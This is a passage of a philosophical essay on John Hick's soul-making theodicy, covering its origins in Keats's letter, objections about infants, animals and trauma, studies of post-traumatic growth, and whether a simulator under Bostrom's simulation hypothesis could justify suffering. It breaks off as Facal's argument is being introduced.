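# The vale of soul-making: John Hick's theodicy and suffering in simulated worlds

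## From Keats's letter to Hick's argument

A theodicy is an account of the reasons that would justify a good God, or another creator, in allowing suffering. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theodicies* surveys the main kinds. Some philosophers treat suffering as punishment for sin, some as a result of free will, and some as a way for people to grow closer to one another or to God. According to another account, the soul-making theodicy, people form a mature moral character through their own responses to hardship, so a creator who wanted mature persons would have to put them in a world with hardship. The British philosopher John Hick (1922–2012) gave this view its best-known form in *Evil and the God of Love* (1966), and he took its name from a letter by the poet John Keats.

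In *The Problem of Evil*, Hick (1963) presents a dilemma. A perfectly loving God must wish to abolish evil, and an all-powerful God must be able to, yet evil exists. Moral evil is the harm that agents do by choosing wrongly, and Hick includes war, oppression and poverty in it. Natural evil is harm that no human agent chose, such as harm from earthquakes, drought and much disease. Hick thinks misused freedom plays at least some part in most human pain, but it does not explain earthquakes, for which only the creator seems responsible. In his view, a theodicy can succeed without explaining each instance of evil if it shows that evil does not ultimately rule out rational belief in God.

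According to the simulation hypothesis, our world is a computer simulation. Whoever runs it (the simulator) would then, like God in Hick's argument, have made a world with suffering in it. A simulator would have great but limited power and knowledge, and nobody knows what its motives would be. Whether Hick's reasons could also excuse a simulator depends on how many concern persons and virtue in general, and how many concern things that only God could want or do.

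### Keats's school for souls

The phrase "vale of Soul-making" comes from a long journal letter that Keats wrote in instalments between 14 February and 3 May 1819 to his brother George and sister-in-law Georgiana, who had settled in America. The passage dates from April 1819, but the exact day is uncertain. Sidney Colvin's edition, *Letters of John Keats to His Family and Friends*, places it between entries of 28 and 30 April, while an online excerpt headed *World of Pains and Troubles* gives 21 April. Keats headed the nearest earlier entry only "Wednesday Evening", and both 21 and 28 April were Wednesdays that year.

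Keats had been reading a history of America and Voltaire's book on the age of Louis XIV, and the lot of ordinary people in both depressed him. He thought that even people far from European civilisation had pains as hard to bear as bailiffs and debts. He doubted that some rare Socrates could make mankind happy, and doubted that it would help. A perfectly happy person, he argued, would find death unbearable, because all the troubles now spread over years would pile up in the last days. He also thought that nature made such happiness impossible. A rose with feelings would enjoy a fine morning, but then a cold wind would come which it could neither escape nor destroy.

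After expressing this pessimism about progress, Keats criticizes the religious consolation that the world is a "vale of tears" from which God will one day lift us into heaven by an "arbitrary interposition". He calls this a "little circumscribed straightened notion". He objects that it gives the world no use, because if God simply removes people from their troubles, the troubles did nothing for them.

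Keats's own proposal distinguishes intelligences from souls. Intelligences are "atoms of perception", sparks of God that know and see and are pure. There may be millions of them, and nothing distinguishes one from another. An intelligence becomes a soul when it acquires an identity, when it "is personally itself" and can have a happiness peculiar to it. This requires an intelligence, a human heart, and a world where the two can act on each other. To put this "in the most homely form possible", Keats compares the world to a school that teaches little children to read, the heart to the hornbook used there (a reading sheet mounted on a paddle and protected by transparent horn), and the soul to the child who has learned to read. The child reads its own heart, which has something written on it only because it has had to "feel and suffer in a thousand diverse ways". Since lives differ, the souls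 they produce differ too.

Keats assumes immortality "for the purpose of showing a thought", and he considers his scheme a grander system of salvation than Christianity. He also sees a flaw in it: children who die early return to God as mere sparks, because they have had no time to form an identity.

Keats's argument has a larger gap that he does not mention. It shows, at most, that intelligences need varied experience to become different from one another. It does not explain why the experience has to hurt, since people's pleasures differ as much as their griefs. To get from variety to pain, he would need to claim, as Hick does, that souls require something only pain can supply.

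### What Hick put in place of the Fall

Hick wrote against the explanation of evil that had dominated Western Christianity since Augustine (354–430). Augustine held that everything God made is good in its own way, and that evil is the spoiling of something good, which began when creatures God had made perfect freely chose to turn away from him. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Hick* reports Hick's main objection, that this Fall is "either impossible, or else so very possible as to be excusable". If the creatures lived face to face with infinite goodness, it is absurd to suppose that rebellion could have tempted them. If God was less plain to them, the circumstances were weighted against them and they had an excuse.

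Ryzhakov (2024), in *Early John Hick on Theistic Religion and His Type of Theodicy*, collects the other complaints. Death, disease and natural disasters existed long before there were human beings to sin. It would be unjust to make all later generations suffer for the first one. Hick also thinks that calling evil a mere lack of good is a trick of vocabulary, like abolishing the word "small" and describing things only as more or less large. Ryzhakov fairly answers that Augustine meant only to deny that evil exists independently of good things, not to make it less real. Hick had made the same point on Augustine's behalf in his 1963 textbook.

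In Hick's alternative, human beings began immature rather than perfect, and the justification of evil lies in what they are to become. He called this an Irenaean theodicy, after Irenaeus, a second-century bishop who taught that God had made man in his "image" but had not yet brought him to his "likeness". Hick accepts that, on this view, God shares the responsibility for evil.

Scholars have disputed the name "Irenaean". Ryzhakov finds too little ground either for the label or for the sharp opposition between two Christian traditions. Scott's *Suffering and soul-making* (2010) adds Origen of Alexandria (about 185–254) as another ancestor. In a comic round-table of theologians that Scott wrote for OUPblog, Origen describes minds that drifted away from God before time began, and a cosmos that God made to catch them, a "schoolroom and hospital" from which all may eventually return. Hick replies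 that this makes perfect sense to him, while Irenaeus wonders whether Hick should be there at all and finds Origen "a little far out". The dialogue is not evidence of influence, but Hick and Origen do both see the world as a school, believe in growth after death, and hope that everyone will reach God. However, Origen's minds start out in harmony and then fall, which is the pattern Hick rejected in Augustine. A review in Reading Religion notes that Mark Edwards and Panayiotis Tzamalikos contest whether Origen taught this descent of souls. The argument itself depends little on who inspired it. Hick said in 1963 that one could defend his picture of the world "whether or not set in Irenaeus' theological framework".

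### The premises

*Evil and the God of Love* went through several later editions. Ryzhakov finds no critical change in them, the chief addition being a chapter on newer work about free will. Hick argues in continuous prose, but the argument breaks into steps:

1. God creates human beings in two stages. They exist first as intelligent, social animals with a capacity for morality and religion (the "image" of God). Through their own free decisions they then grow into morally and spiritually mature persons (the "likeness").
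2. People can come to know and love God freely only at an "epistemic distance", that is, in a world where God's existence is not evident to them.
3. Goodness that a person has built up by choosing rightly under temptation is worth more than goodness received ready-made, and worth enough to outweigh the suffering on the way to it.
4. Nobody can build up such goodness in a world without real danger, real hardship and the possibility of doing wrong.
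5. The process continues after death until every person has completed it, and it ends in an unending good.

So a good and all-powerful God could have reason to make a world with suffering in it. *A Modern Irenaean Theodicy* (1976) explicitly states a moral principle that this inference requires: an agent may bring about something bad and still be good, provided that the bad thing is necessary for an ultimately good state of affairs that the agent also brings about. For an omnipotent agent, "necessary" has to mean logically necessary, because God could overcome any other obstacle. A simulator might also cite practical obstacles as a justification.

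*Soul-making and social progress* (Hemmingsen, 2019) shows that Hick has separate answers, one for spiritual and one for moral immaturity, to why God would create people in two stages instead of making them perfect at the start. The spiritual answer is epistemic distance. If God had created people in his direct presence, they would have been "automatically conscious" of his limitless power and goodness, and this awareness would have compelled them into a relationship with him. At a distance, they can live as if nature were all there is, or they can come to see God at work in it, which is what Hick means by faith. This explains why God would hide, but not why anyone should get hurt. It also assumes a creator who wants people to love him freely, and a simulator might be just as hidden from us without wanting that.

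Moral immaturity is harder to defend, and Hick's position on it changed. The philosopher J. L. Mackie had argued in 1955 that God could have made free people who always choose rightly. Hick replied in 1963 that such people might seem free to themselves and one another but would not be free in relation to God, like a patient who carries out a hypnotist's suggestions and believes the choices are his own. In a later restatement, which Hemmingsen quotes, Hick concedes that a perfectly good being could be free to sin and never do it, just as a moving body keeps its course under Newton's first law when nothing interferes. Such a being would always overcome even real temptations, as orthodox Christians believe Jesus did.

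After that concession, the argument depends mainly on the third premise. Hick prefers people who struggle towards goodness to people who have it from the start because he thinks virtues that are the "hard-won deposit" of a person's own right decisions are intrinsically more valuable. He admits that this is a basic value judgement "which cannot be established by argument", so he can only present it and hope that others find it as compelling as he does. Many people do admire the recovered alcoholic's sobriety more than that of someone who never cared for drink. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points to a tension in Hick's own theology, because God's virtues are supposed to be the best there are and God did not acquire them. The judgement is about virtue, so it would be as true or as false in a simulated world as in a created one.

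It also shows how much Hick's view differs from Keats's. Keats's sparks begin pure, lacking only individuality, and gain an identity, which he doesn't rule out could be a wicked one. Hick's people begin as self-willed animals and are meant to develop a good character. Keats also attributes the change mostly to circumstances, which he calls "fortifiers or alterers" of a person's nature, whereas Hick thinks people must bring it about through their own choices. A hardship that made someone patient without any choice on their part would make a soul by Keats's standard, but by Hick's it would produce another ready-made virtue.

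### A world where nothing hurts

Hick argues for the fourth premise by elimination. He imagines the world as a paradise where pain is impossible, and asks what else would have to change. A murderer's knife would turn to paper and his bullets to air. A robbed bank's safe would miraculously refill. Fraud and treason would leave society undamaged. A climber or a child who fell from a height would float to the ground, and a reckless driver would never hit anything. Nobody would need to work, since idleness would do no harm.

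Nature could not follow general laws in such a place. Gravity would have to act on a dropped cup but not on a dropped child, and a solid wall would have to soften whenever somebody was about to hit their head on it. There would be no sciences, because there would be no stable order to investigate. Hick says life would be like a dream in which we "float and drift at ease".

The virtues lose their purpose in a painless world for different reasons. Courage and fortitude are ways of facing danger and difficulty, and this world has neither. Kindness, generosity and unselfishness are responses to other people's needs, but nobody here has any real needs. Prudence is care about consequences, and here every consequence is harmless. In our world, a parent might have fenced the roof before the child fell, a passer-by might risk broken arms to catch her, and a neighbour might sit up with her afterwards.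 In the painless world she floats down whether or not anyone does these things, so there is nothing left for a good person to do that a bad person fails to do. Hick adds that if harming someone is part of what we mean by a wrong action, then the inhabitants can do nothing wrong, and nothing right as distinct from wrong.

That last step is too quick. A man who tries to stab his brother, only for the knife to turn to paper, has harmed nobody, but he wanted to, and most people would call him wicked. Malice could survive as a wish, at least until everyone learned that knives turn to paper. The main conclusion still holds, though. People who can never affect how anyone fares get no practice in caring about others, and a world ideal for pleasure would be "the worst of all possible worlds" for forming character.

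Hick contrasts this with an assumption he finds in sceptics such as David Hume, that God made the world as a home for finished creatures. On that assumption, God is like someone building a cage for a pet, and every discomfort counts against the builder. Hick instead compares us to children, whose parents want more for them than immediate pleasure. He concludes that a soul-making world must have dependable laws and real perils, and that if it lacked our particular perils "it would have to contain others instead". The comparison with paradise cannot settle how many perils there must be or how bad they must be, because it compares our world only with one that has none. The worst suffering, and suffering that builds no character, still need explaining. Hick sets animal pain aside as a separate "large and intractable problem".

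### Completion after death

Hick acknowledges that hardship does not reliably improve people. Danger and calamity sometimes produce courage and patience, but sometimes they produce resentment, fear, "grasping selfishness" and the disintegration of character. He therefore thinks soul-making would be a "very partial and fragmentary success" if it ended at death, and infers that it must continue. In his later book *Death and Eternal Life*, he suggested that our life may be one of a series, each lived in a new world and ending in death, until the person is complete. This also deals with the difficulty that stopped Keats, since a child who dies at two can still learn in further worlds.

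Hick used a thought experiment to show that a person could appear in another world. A man vanishes in London and an exact "replica", with his body, memories and habits, appears in New York; we would take it to be the same man. Next, he dies in London and the replica appears in New York. Hick thinks we would still take it to be the same man, even with the corpse in front of us. Finally, the replica appears in a different world with its own space. Hick stipulates that there can be only one replica of each person. He offered the case as proof of a logical possibility and did not insist that resurrection works this way. A creator would need a complete specification of the person and somewhere to put him, which is much less than omnipotence.

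Hick's fifth premise requires more than survival. In *Evil and the Infinite Future Good*, a selection from *Evil and the God of Love*, Hick (1966) insists that in the end every person will be completed and all suffering will have become a phase in God's good purpose. If any life is finally wasted, he argues, "either God is not perfect in love or He is not sovereign". The premise therefore satisfies what one may call a victim-centred constraint, that suffering must be justified by a good to the person who suffers and not only to others. Without this constraint, the principle about necessary conditions would let a creator ruin one person's life to improve another's character.

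Hick distinguishes this from a "book-keeping view", on which heaven would compensate each person in proportion to their injuries. He expects one common good for all, unending and therefore infinite, which would make any finite suffering on the way to it worthwhile. But an infinite good would also outweigh ten times the pain there has actually been, so it cannot by itself show that God was right to allow this much. Only the claim that the suffering was needed could do that, so the argument still depends on the third and fourth premises.

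Hick himself raises the objection that the memory of agonies, one's own and other people's, would spoil heaven. He quotes the French writer Léon Bloy, who said that suffering passes but the fact of having suffered never does. Hick offers two guesses in reply and doesn't choose between them. Perhaps the scars remain and universal forgiveness transfigures them, or perhaps the journey is so long that the memory of earthly life dims "to the point of extinction". The second guess fits badly with his claim that the people who reach heaven will themselves see their sufferings as justified, because they cannot judge what they no longer remember.

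## Suffering that builds no character

Maller (2009), in *Animals and the Problem of Evil in Recent Theodicies*, quotes Hick's admission that soul-making seems to fail in our world "at least as often as it succeeds". Many of Hick's critics point to people and animals whose suffering did not improve them, or never could have, and ask what justifies it. Others object that nobody needed to start out immature.

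### Why not create people good?

Hick answers that, in his judgement, virtue won through struggle is worth more than ready-made virtue. This fits awkwardly with his belief in a God who never had to acquire virtue. A defender could reply that struggle adds value only in creatures, because it makes their goodness their own work, whereas God's goodness never came from anyone else. That removes the contradiction but leaves open how much a creature has to go through before its goodness counts as its own.

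Hemmingsen presses this point with a scale from 0 (complete moral immaturity) to 100 (perfection). If only the full climb from 0 produces the most valuable kind of virtue, then a child whose society gives her a start at 20 loses something, and Hick ought to oppose that sort of progress. If a shorter climb produces virtue of the same value, then God could have started everyone at 99. Hick says that people have to become good by overcoming an innate selfishness, which is inevitable given their continuity with other animals. But on his view God chose to create people through evolution from other animals, and so chose how selfish they would be at the start.

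The American philosopher G. Stanley Kane doubted in *The Failure of Soul-Making Theodicy* (1975) that virtue needs evil at all. According to Gould's *Is Evil Necessary for Soul-Making?*, Kane argued that people can develop courage by persevering with any long and difficult task, such as writing a dissertation, and compassion by sympathising with someone else writing one. Gould concludes that God permits and uses evil but does not need it.

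Kane's examples still contain some hardship. A dissertation takes perseverance because it can go wrong, and PEPED's *Extract 1* (2012) reprints a textbook passage in which Hick lists "failure, sorrow, frustration, and defeat" among the things a soul-making world must make possible. Doctoral students also seldom need the kind of courage it takes to run into a burning house. But we value that courage largely because houses burn. Hick would have to say that it is worth having fires so that people can be brave about them. Without that further judgement, his argument gives God a reason to allow frustration and failure, but not yet cancer.

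Earp makes a similar point about the physical world in *God and the Problem of Evil* (2024). He imagines a parent setting up a playroom for two children. She could pad every surface and supply ice cream and films all day. She could provide ordinary toys, including a bat that one child might use to hit the other. Or she could occasionally slip poison into their meals, leaving one child seriously ill or dead. Earp agrees with Hick that the padded room would be bad for the children. He asks why God made a world like the room with the poison, when the one with the bat already allows temptation, injury and forgiveness.

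Hick replies, in a passage quoted in the course notes *Madden and Hare*, that if God had removed Hitler in infancy, we would now complain about Mussolini, and there would be "nowhere to stop, short of divinely arranged paradise". The notes rightly call this a slippery-slope fallacy. People might well still complain about the worst remaining evil, but that evil would be less bad. A parent who locks up the poison doesn't have to pad the walls too. Hick's reply does show that no exact amount of evil is obviously the right one, but God could still have chosen a lower amount.

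### The infant and the fawn

One objection to Hick's theodicy is that some sufferers never have an opportunity to grow. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits this objection to Puccetti, in *The Loving God* (1967), and gives the examples of infants who die of disease and adults who die of a stroke without warning. When hardship makes someone bitter, Hick can say that they had an opportunity to grow and freely responded badly. He cannot say this of an infant with a fatal illness, because she does not yet make moral choices.

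Hick's answer is that the infant can still mature in a life after this one, but that doesn't explain her illness. If she can mature in another world without having learned anything from her pain in this one, then her own growth did not require the pain. Heaven might compensate her for it, but the philosopher Stephen Maitzen argues that compensation doesn't justify suffering. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares a parent who beats a child and afterwards gives her toys, which neither explain nor excuse the beating. Eternal happiness is a far greater gift than toys, but the difficulty remains. If one person suffers a brutal racist assault and another does not, and both reach heaven, we can still ask why God spared only one of them. A creator who cannot offer any further life has an even weaker defense of the infant's suffering.

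Animals raise the same difficulty, and most people do not expect them to have an afterlife. In a well-known example from 1979, the American philosopher William Rowe describes a fawn badly burned in a forest fire. It lies in agony for several days and dies, and no human ever learns of it. Hick suggests that animals live from one instant to the next, with a "happy blindness" to future pain and death. Maller answers that apes and parrots can respond to complex questions, that scrub jays seem to remember particular past events, and that elephants behave as though they mourn. He also cites work suggesting that pain begins at about the same threshold in humans and other vertebrates. This last point matters most here, because burns can hurt a fawn even if Hick is right that it cannot dread death.

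The British philosopher Richard Swinburne argues that the fawn's pain serves a purpose, because some fawns have to get caught in fires for other deer to have the opportunity to intentionally avoid fires or rescue their young. Maller objects that deer run from smoke by instinct and don't need to watch another deer burn. Hick was also unconvinced. In a review of Swinburne's book, he wrote that a wounded lion that struggles to live is not showing the human quality of courage. This seems right, but it means that Hick can't claim that animals suffer in order to develop virtues.

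Hick suggests in *Evil and the God of Love* that other animals help to maintain epistemic distance. Because people belong to a long chain of living things, they can see themselves as products of nature and are free to overlook God. If so, the fawn suffers for the sake of human freedom and gets nothing from it. It is also hard to see why the chain had to include so much pain, since animals suffered for hundreds of millions of years before there were any people who needed epistemic distance from God.

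### People whom suffering breaks

Adults who survive torture or a death camp may have had no chance to grow from it, even though they can make moral choices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that some traumas devastate a person so completely that growth is psychologically impossible, and that it would then be wrong to blame the victim for missing an opportunity. Earp adds that evil falls very unevenly. Some people suffer one disaster after another until they despair or kill themselves, while others hardly suffer at all. This would matter less if God were improving the species, since later generations could learn from what earlier ones went through. Hick rules that out by describing soul-making as a pilgrimage within each individual life, and he thinks people probably lived on much the same moral plane four thousand years ago as they do today.

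The Welsh philosopher D. Z. Phillips argued in *The Problem of Evil and the Problem of God* (2004) that anyone who looks for the use of such horrors has already failed to take them seriously. He also thought the search corrupts the virtues it is meant to explain, because a person who sees someone else's agony as a chance to develop his own character is not being compassionate.

Hick replied in 2007 that Phillips had misunderstood him and that he had never held that each evil brings its own benefit. In his view, God has a reason for creating a world with dependable laws and free people, and some things that happen in such a world will do nobody any good. Similarly, a government that builds roads knows that people will die on them, but it can defend building them without claiming that any particular death served a purpose.

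This reply removes the worst implication of soul-making, that a camp guard's cruelty served his prisoners' moral development. It also answers part of Phillips's complaint about compassion, because a rescuer's only concern can be the victim even if the world that makes rescue possible has a further purpose. But while a government allows road deaths because it can't prevent them all without closing the roads, an omnipotent God could prevent the worst atrocities one at a time, often without anyone noticing, for instance by giving a tyrant a weak heart. To explain why God doesn't, Hick has to fall back on the argument that once God started preventing evils, there would be nowhere to stop.

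It is also unclear whether the arrangement is good for the people it harms most. Road users generally benefit from roads and accept some risk in return, but a child who dies in a massacre has benefited little from free will and natural law and never accepted the risk.

### Suffering that improves someone else

Swinburne argues that such victims do receive a good, that of "being of use". The victims of the transatlantic slave trade, for example, gave other people opportunities to respond virtuously, and Swinburne thinks that having served a good purpose is valuable for a person even if they never chose to. The idea is recognisable, since people who give their lives for others often think it an honour. But they chose to, and we admire them largely for that choice. Laura Ekstrom, an American philosopher, objects that a God who used people in this way without their consent would violate their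 dignity.

Eleonore Stump, another American philosopher, defends the victim-centred constraint, which requires that suffering bring some good to the sufferer. Not all theists accept it. Maller suggests that God's love, if it exists, might be for humanity in general, much as a person can love a species of animal without loving every member. That would explain any amount of individual misery, but it means giving up Hick's claim that God will bring every person to completion.

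In *How reincarnations can resolve moral issues for non-sufferer-focused theodicies*, Ron (2025) distinguishes two worries about suffering that benefits someone else. The first is the Kantian worry that God would be treating the sufferer merely as a means. The second is that the suffering would remain undefeated. In Stump's definition, a benefit defeats someone's suffering if it comes primarily to that person, could not have come without the suffering, and significantly outweighs it. Hick's infinite future good would outweigh any suffering. But by Hick's own account, a particular atrocity need not contribute to that good, so the good would compensate the victim without defeating the suffering.

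Ron's solution is that people live many lives. In some they suffer for others, in some they benefit from the suffering of others, and God ensures that everyone gains overall. Ron anticipates the objection that God would then resemble a doctor who cures a patient and steals his wallet. The patient is better off, but the theft is still wrong because the doctor could have cured him without it. Ron replies that God is more like a doctor who charges a standard fee to keep the hospital open. He argues that a just God won't let people benefit from others' suffering unless they take on a share of the suffering themselves, so each person's own suffering is a condition of the benefits.

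The comparison fails over the fee, because a hospital charges to cover its costs and an omnipotent God has none. Fairness can determine how people should divide the suffering there is, but not how much there should be, because everyone would be treated just as fairly if all the shares were a tenth of the size.

*A Luzzattian world-building theodicy* (Ron, 2026) does try to justify the amount of suffering. It borrows from Moshe Chaim Luzzatto, an eighteenth-century Italian rabbi, the idea that God created evil so that people could remove it. Ron thinks it is a great good for creatures to be "mini creators" who finish the world themselves. He compares God's plan to a yo-yo trick, which is more impressive the further the yo-yo unwinds before it rolls back up. The worse the evils are at the start, the more people achieve by ending them. Because the achievement may come centuries after the suffering,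 the theory, unlike soul-making, covers dying infants and even the animals that lived before humans.

However, this seems to misplace what makes such achievements great. Smallpox killed enormous numbers of people before vaccination ended it in the 1970s. Ending it was a great achievement because of the people it would otherwise have killed. The earlier deaths showed how dangerous the disease was, but nobody would say that the doctors' work would have been worth more if smallpox had killed twice as many children first. The children who died also had no part in the achievement. Ron sees this, and suggests an afterlife or further lives as an answer for readers who expect God to be good to each individual.

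### Whether to relieve suffering

If hardship builds character, a bystander might wonder whether to leave people to it. Hick's answer draws on his view that it is good that we can't see the point of much suffering. In *God, Evil and Mystery* (Hick, 1968), he complains that Puccetti left this view out, and that his summary of Hick's appeal to mystery therefore "ignores a crucial aspect" of the theodicy.

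Hemmingsen quotes Rowe's account of the argument, which describes a world where people suffer only if they deserve it or need it to grow, and where everyone knows this. Nobody there would try to relieve anyone else's pain, because the sufferer would either deserve it or be about to benefit from it. People would also make little effort against evil in general. Those efforts are a large part of how people grow, so there would be much less soul-making in such a world. People feel compassion only if suffering looks undeserved and pointless, as it does in our world. It follows that the bystander should help, and that helping is one of the main ways hardship builds character.

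Hemmingsen argues that this answer makes social progress a problem for Hick. If it would be bad for God to give us a world without useless suffering, it should also be bad for us to build one, since our descendants would have just as little to struggle against. Hick might say that we should try anyway because the effort is good for us, but then we would be sacrificing our descendants' growth to our own, and Hick defines moral evil as that kind of selfishness. He might also say that natural evils such as disease will always give us enough to struggle against, but then it would be bad to cure too many diseases. Hemmingsen concludes that Hick can approve of attempts at social progress only as long as they fail.

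This is a fair criticism of where Hick's argument leads in the very long run, but it gives nobody a reason to withhold help now. Undeserved suffering is not close to ending, and a bystander can't tell whether it would help someone grow or break them. Ron notes that one may also think God has permissions that we lack, as a parent does, or knows each creature well enough to judge what is good for it.

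A different weakness is that the argument depends on what people believe. Compassion would die out if everyone *knew* that all suffering was deserved or useful, but not if this were true and nobody suspected it. So Hick has shown at most that suffering must look pointless, and an all-powerful God could presumably make some of it look worse than it was. Hick could object that such a deception would be unworthy of God, but he would then have to explain why it is worse than letting the suffering be real.

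### Whether people do grow

Hick's theory doesn't require everyone to improve through hardship, but it would be hard to defend if hardly anyone did. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that many people become more generous or compassionate through suffering, though it cites no study. Psychologists have mostly investigated this by asking people afterwards. In the Posttraumatic Growth Inventory, a standard questionnaire, people rate how far they have experienced each of 21 positive changes, such as feeling closer to others, as a result of their crisis. Many report a good deal of growth. But to answer accurately, they would have to remember what they were like before, compare that with the present, and work out how much of the difference the crisis caused.

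Patricia Frazier and colleagues (2009), in *Does Self-Reported Posttraumatic Growth Reflect Genuine Positive Change?*, checked people's reports of growth after trauma against measurements taken before and after it. They gave a large group of American undergraduates questionnaires about such things as their relationships and sense of meaning in life, then repeated them about two months later. Between the two, 122 of the students went through a traumatic event. How much these students said they had grown was generally unrelated to how much their answers had changed. On average, those who reported more growth had become more distressed, while those whose questionnaire scores had improved had become less distressed. Two months is a short time, and some people may take years to grow, but the result suggests that reports of growth are partly a way of coping.

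*Does Growth Require Suffering?* (Judith Mangelsdorf, Michael Eid and Maike Luhmann, 2019) addresses a question even closer to Hick's. It combined 122 studies that had followed more than 98,000 people in total over time. Self-esteem, relationships and the sense of being in control of one's life tended to improve after both bad and good events, and there was no general evidence that bad events did more. Spirituality and meaning showed no growth. Most of the studies with a comparison group found no significant difference between people who had been through the event and those who had not, so some of the improvement may simply have come with time.

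These results count against the popular belief that suffering reliably improves people, and they fit Kane's view that people can grow without it. They are less decisive against Hick, because self-esteem is different from courage or compassion, and someone could become kinder while feeling worse about themselves. The studies leave out everyone who died, and probably many who were too badly hurt to fill in a questionnaire, so they may make hardship look more beneficial than it is.

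More importantly, the studies can only measure growth in this life. Hick expects soul-making to continue in other worlds, so he could accept that most people gain nothing from their troubles here. No study of living people could prove him wrong about that. But he expects hardship to build character in those worlds because he thinks he has seen it do so in this one. Evidence that it rarely does so here would therefore weaken his reason for expecting it there.

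## Could a good simulator allow our world?

Hick started from belief in a good God and asked whether the world's suffering rules that belief out. We have no comparable starting belief in a good simulator, because we don't know whether a simulator exists or what it would be like. The suffering in our world may be evidence on both questions.

### Bostrom's three alternatives

The simulation hypothesis owes its place in philosophy largely to Nick Bostrom. In *Are you living in a computer simulation?*, Bostrom (2003) considers "posthuman" civilisations, which have acquired most of the technology that physical laws allow. They could run ancestor-simulations, which reproduce the whole mental history of a species like ours. Bostrom assumes that a computer would be conscious if it copied the workings of a brain in enough detail. He estimates that simulating all of human history would take 10³³ to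 10³⁶ operations, and that a planet-sized computer could perform 10⁴² per second. It could therefore simulate our entire history in one second with less than a millionth of its power.

Let f_P be the fraction of human-level civilisations that become posthuman, f_I the fraction of those that are interested in running ancestor-simulations, and N_I the average number that an interested civilisation runs. The fraction of people with experiences like ours who live in simulations is then:

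f_sim = (f_P × f_I × N_I) / (f_P × f_I × N_I + 1)

The product f_P × f_I × N_I is the average number of simulated histories for each unsimulated one. In *The Problem of Evil and the Simulation Hypothesis*, Facal (2024) quotes an example from the philosopher David Chalmers in which one in ten unsimulated populations creates a thousand simulated ones of the same size. There are then a hundred simulated populations for each unsimulated one, so f_sim is 100/101, or about 99%.

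Since N_I would be enormous, f_sim is close to 1 unless one of the other two fractions is close to 0. Bostrom concludes that at least one of these is true:

1. Almost no civilisations like ours become posthuman.
2. Almost no posthuman civilisations are interested in running ancestor-simulations.
3. Almost everyone with experiences like ours lives in a simulation.

If the third is true and nothing distinguishes your experiences from a simulated person's, you should think you are almost certainly simulated. Bostrom divides his confidence roughly evenly among the three.

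Bostrom suggests that the second alternative might be true because advanced civilisations all come to think ancestor-simulations are wrong, given the suffering of the people inside. But he says it is not clear that creating a human race is immoral, since we tend to think it very good that ours exists. He adds that moral agreement would not be enough, because each civilisation would also have to stop anyone who disagreed.

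The second doubt seems stronger than the first. Someone can be glad that humanity exists and still not want to restart its history, including the plagues and the slave ships, when they could make something better. The British philosopher David Pearce makes a similar argument on his website HedWeb. Computing power is finite, so every world like ours takes the place of another, and Pearce asks why posthumans wouldn't run paradises instead. He considers suffering "strong presumptive evidence" that our descendants will never run conscious ancestor-simulations. Hick's case against a painless world would count against a paradise, but not against the many possible worlds with some suffering but less than ours.

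### A creator with limits

Bostrom compares simulators to gods. They made the world their subjects live in, can break its physical laws, and can monitor everything in it. They might even provide an afterlife. Unlike God, however, they have finite resources, so they may be unable to promise the unending good on which Hick relies. They may also be simulated themselves. Bostrom points out that no simulators could be sure they weren't, so all would have a selfish reason to behave well, in case their own simulators rewarded or punished them. This would protect us only if our simulators expected their own simulators to care how they treated us.

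Simulators could also reduce suffering without our noticing. Bostrom mentions worlds in which only a few people are conscious, and a "farfetched" solution to the problem of evil in which nobody ever suffers and all memories of suffering are false. *Simulation Typology and Termination Risks* (Turchin, Batin and colleagues, 2019) suggests a more modest version, in which a benevolent simulator switches off people's experience whenever pain passes a certain threshold. This would suit Hick's purposes rather well, because rescuers would still act out of compassion and nobody would be in agony. But Bostrom points out that you can't take his version seriously while you are suffering, and someone in agony from severe burns knows that no simulator has spared them the pain. The rest of us can't check, so a simulated world could contain less suffering than it appears to, but people in agony know that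 it contains some.

### Blaming the simulators

Some philosophers have used the simulation hypothesis to defend God. Dainton (2018), in *Natural Evil*, supposes that God made an underlying reality with far less natural evil than our world, and that its inhabitants later simulated our world. Earthquakes and cancers are then moral evils, because our simulators chose to include them. God allows them, as he allows murder, to leave agents free. Dainton says that asking why there is so much disease in our world is like asking why there is so much violence in the *Grand Theft Auto* games, because in both cases the designers are at fault.

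The American philosopher David Kyle Johnson draws a similar conclusion, but he means it as a problem for believers. In *Natural Evil and the Simulation Hypothesis* (2011), he addresses theists who say they already know God exists and so don't have to explain natural evil. He argues that this commits them to the "very unpalatable position" that God did not design our universe and that it is most likely a computer simulation. In a later blog post, *The Simulation Hypothesis and the problem of natural evil, part I* (2012), Johnson puts the chance of a simulation at about 20% before considering theology. He gets this figure by giving equal probability to five possibilities: we will one day create a simulated world, or else technical limits, ethical objections, loss of interest or our own destruction will prevent it. This is a weak basis for an estimate, since dividing up the possibilities differently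 would give a different number. Dainton thinks a convinced theist hardly needs such estimates, because if God would not have made this world, and there is no better explanation of natural evil, then somebody else almost certainly made it.

Blaming other creatures for natural evil is an old strategy. Augustine suggested that fallen angels were responsible for some of it. Dainton thinks science has left almost no room for this, because we know that movements in the Earth's crust cause earthquakes. Dustin Crummett, another philosopher who takes the simulation solution seriously, objects that this rules out only demons who intervene in nature. The American philosopher Alvin Plantinga seems to have in mind demons who corrupted the basic order of nature long ago, and they could be responsible for earthquakes even if earthquakes have ordinary physical causes. Crummett instead objects that a struggle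 between demons and angels would be unlikely to produce laws so finely adjusted for life. A simulator could have chosen such laws.

*The Omission Theodicy* (2025), by Brian Cutter and Philip Swenson, uses the same strategy without simulators. They object that the simulation hypothesis invites scepticism about the external world and the past, and waters down the belief that God created our universe. They suggest instead that angels or aliens could have prevented natural evils and culpably failed to.

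Hick argues that the creator had a good reason to include hardship and so did nothing wrong. Dainton's simulation solution instead requires our simulators to have done wrong, because the good that excuses God is their freedom to choose badly. If the simulators had an adequate soul-making reason for our suffering, God could have had the same reason, and the simulators would be unnecessary. Dainton allows that the underlying reality may contain some natural evil for "soul-building", so he may still need a little of Hick's argument.

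The solution also fits poorly with the victim-centred constraint, since we suffer earthquakes for the sake of the simulators' freedom. Cutter and Swenson face the same difficulty with their negligent angels. They reply that letting someone suffer a harm is sometimes permissible when it is the only way to make a vastly greater good available. That may be true, but it is hard to believe that the freedom to build worlds containing childhood cancer is such a good.

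### Suffering as evidence against simulators

Facal thinks that Dainton, Johnson and Crummett have explored only one side of the question. We are much surer that suffering exists than that simulators do, so he takes the suffering as given and asks how likely it makes the simulators. His argument has three premises:

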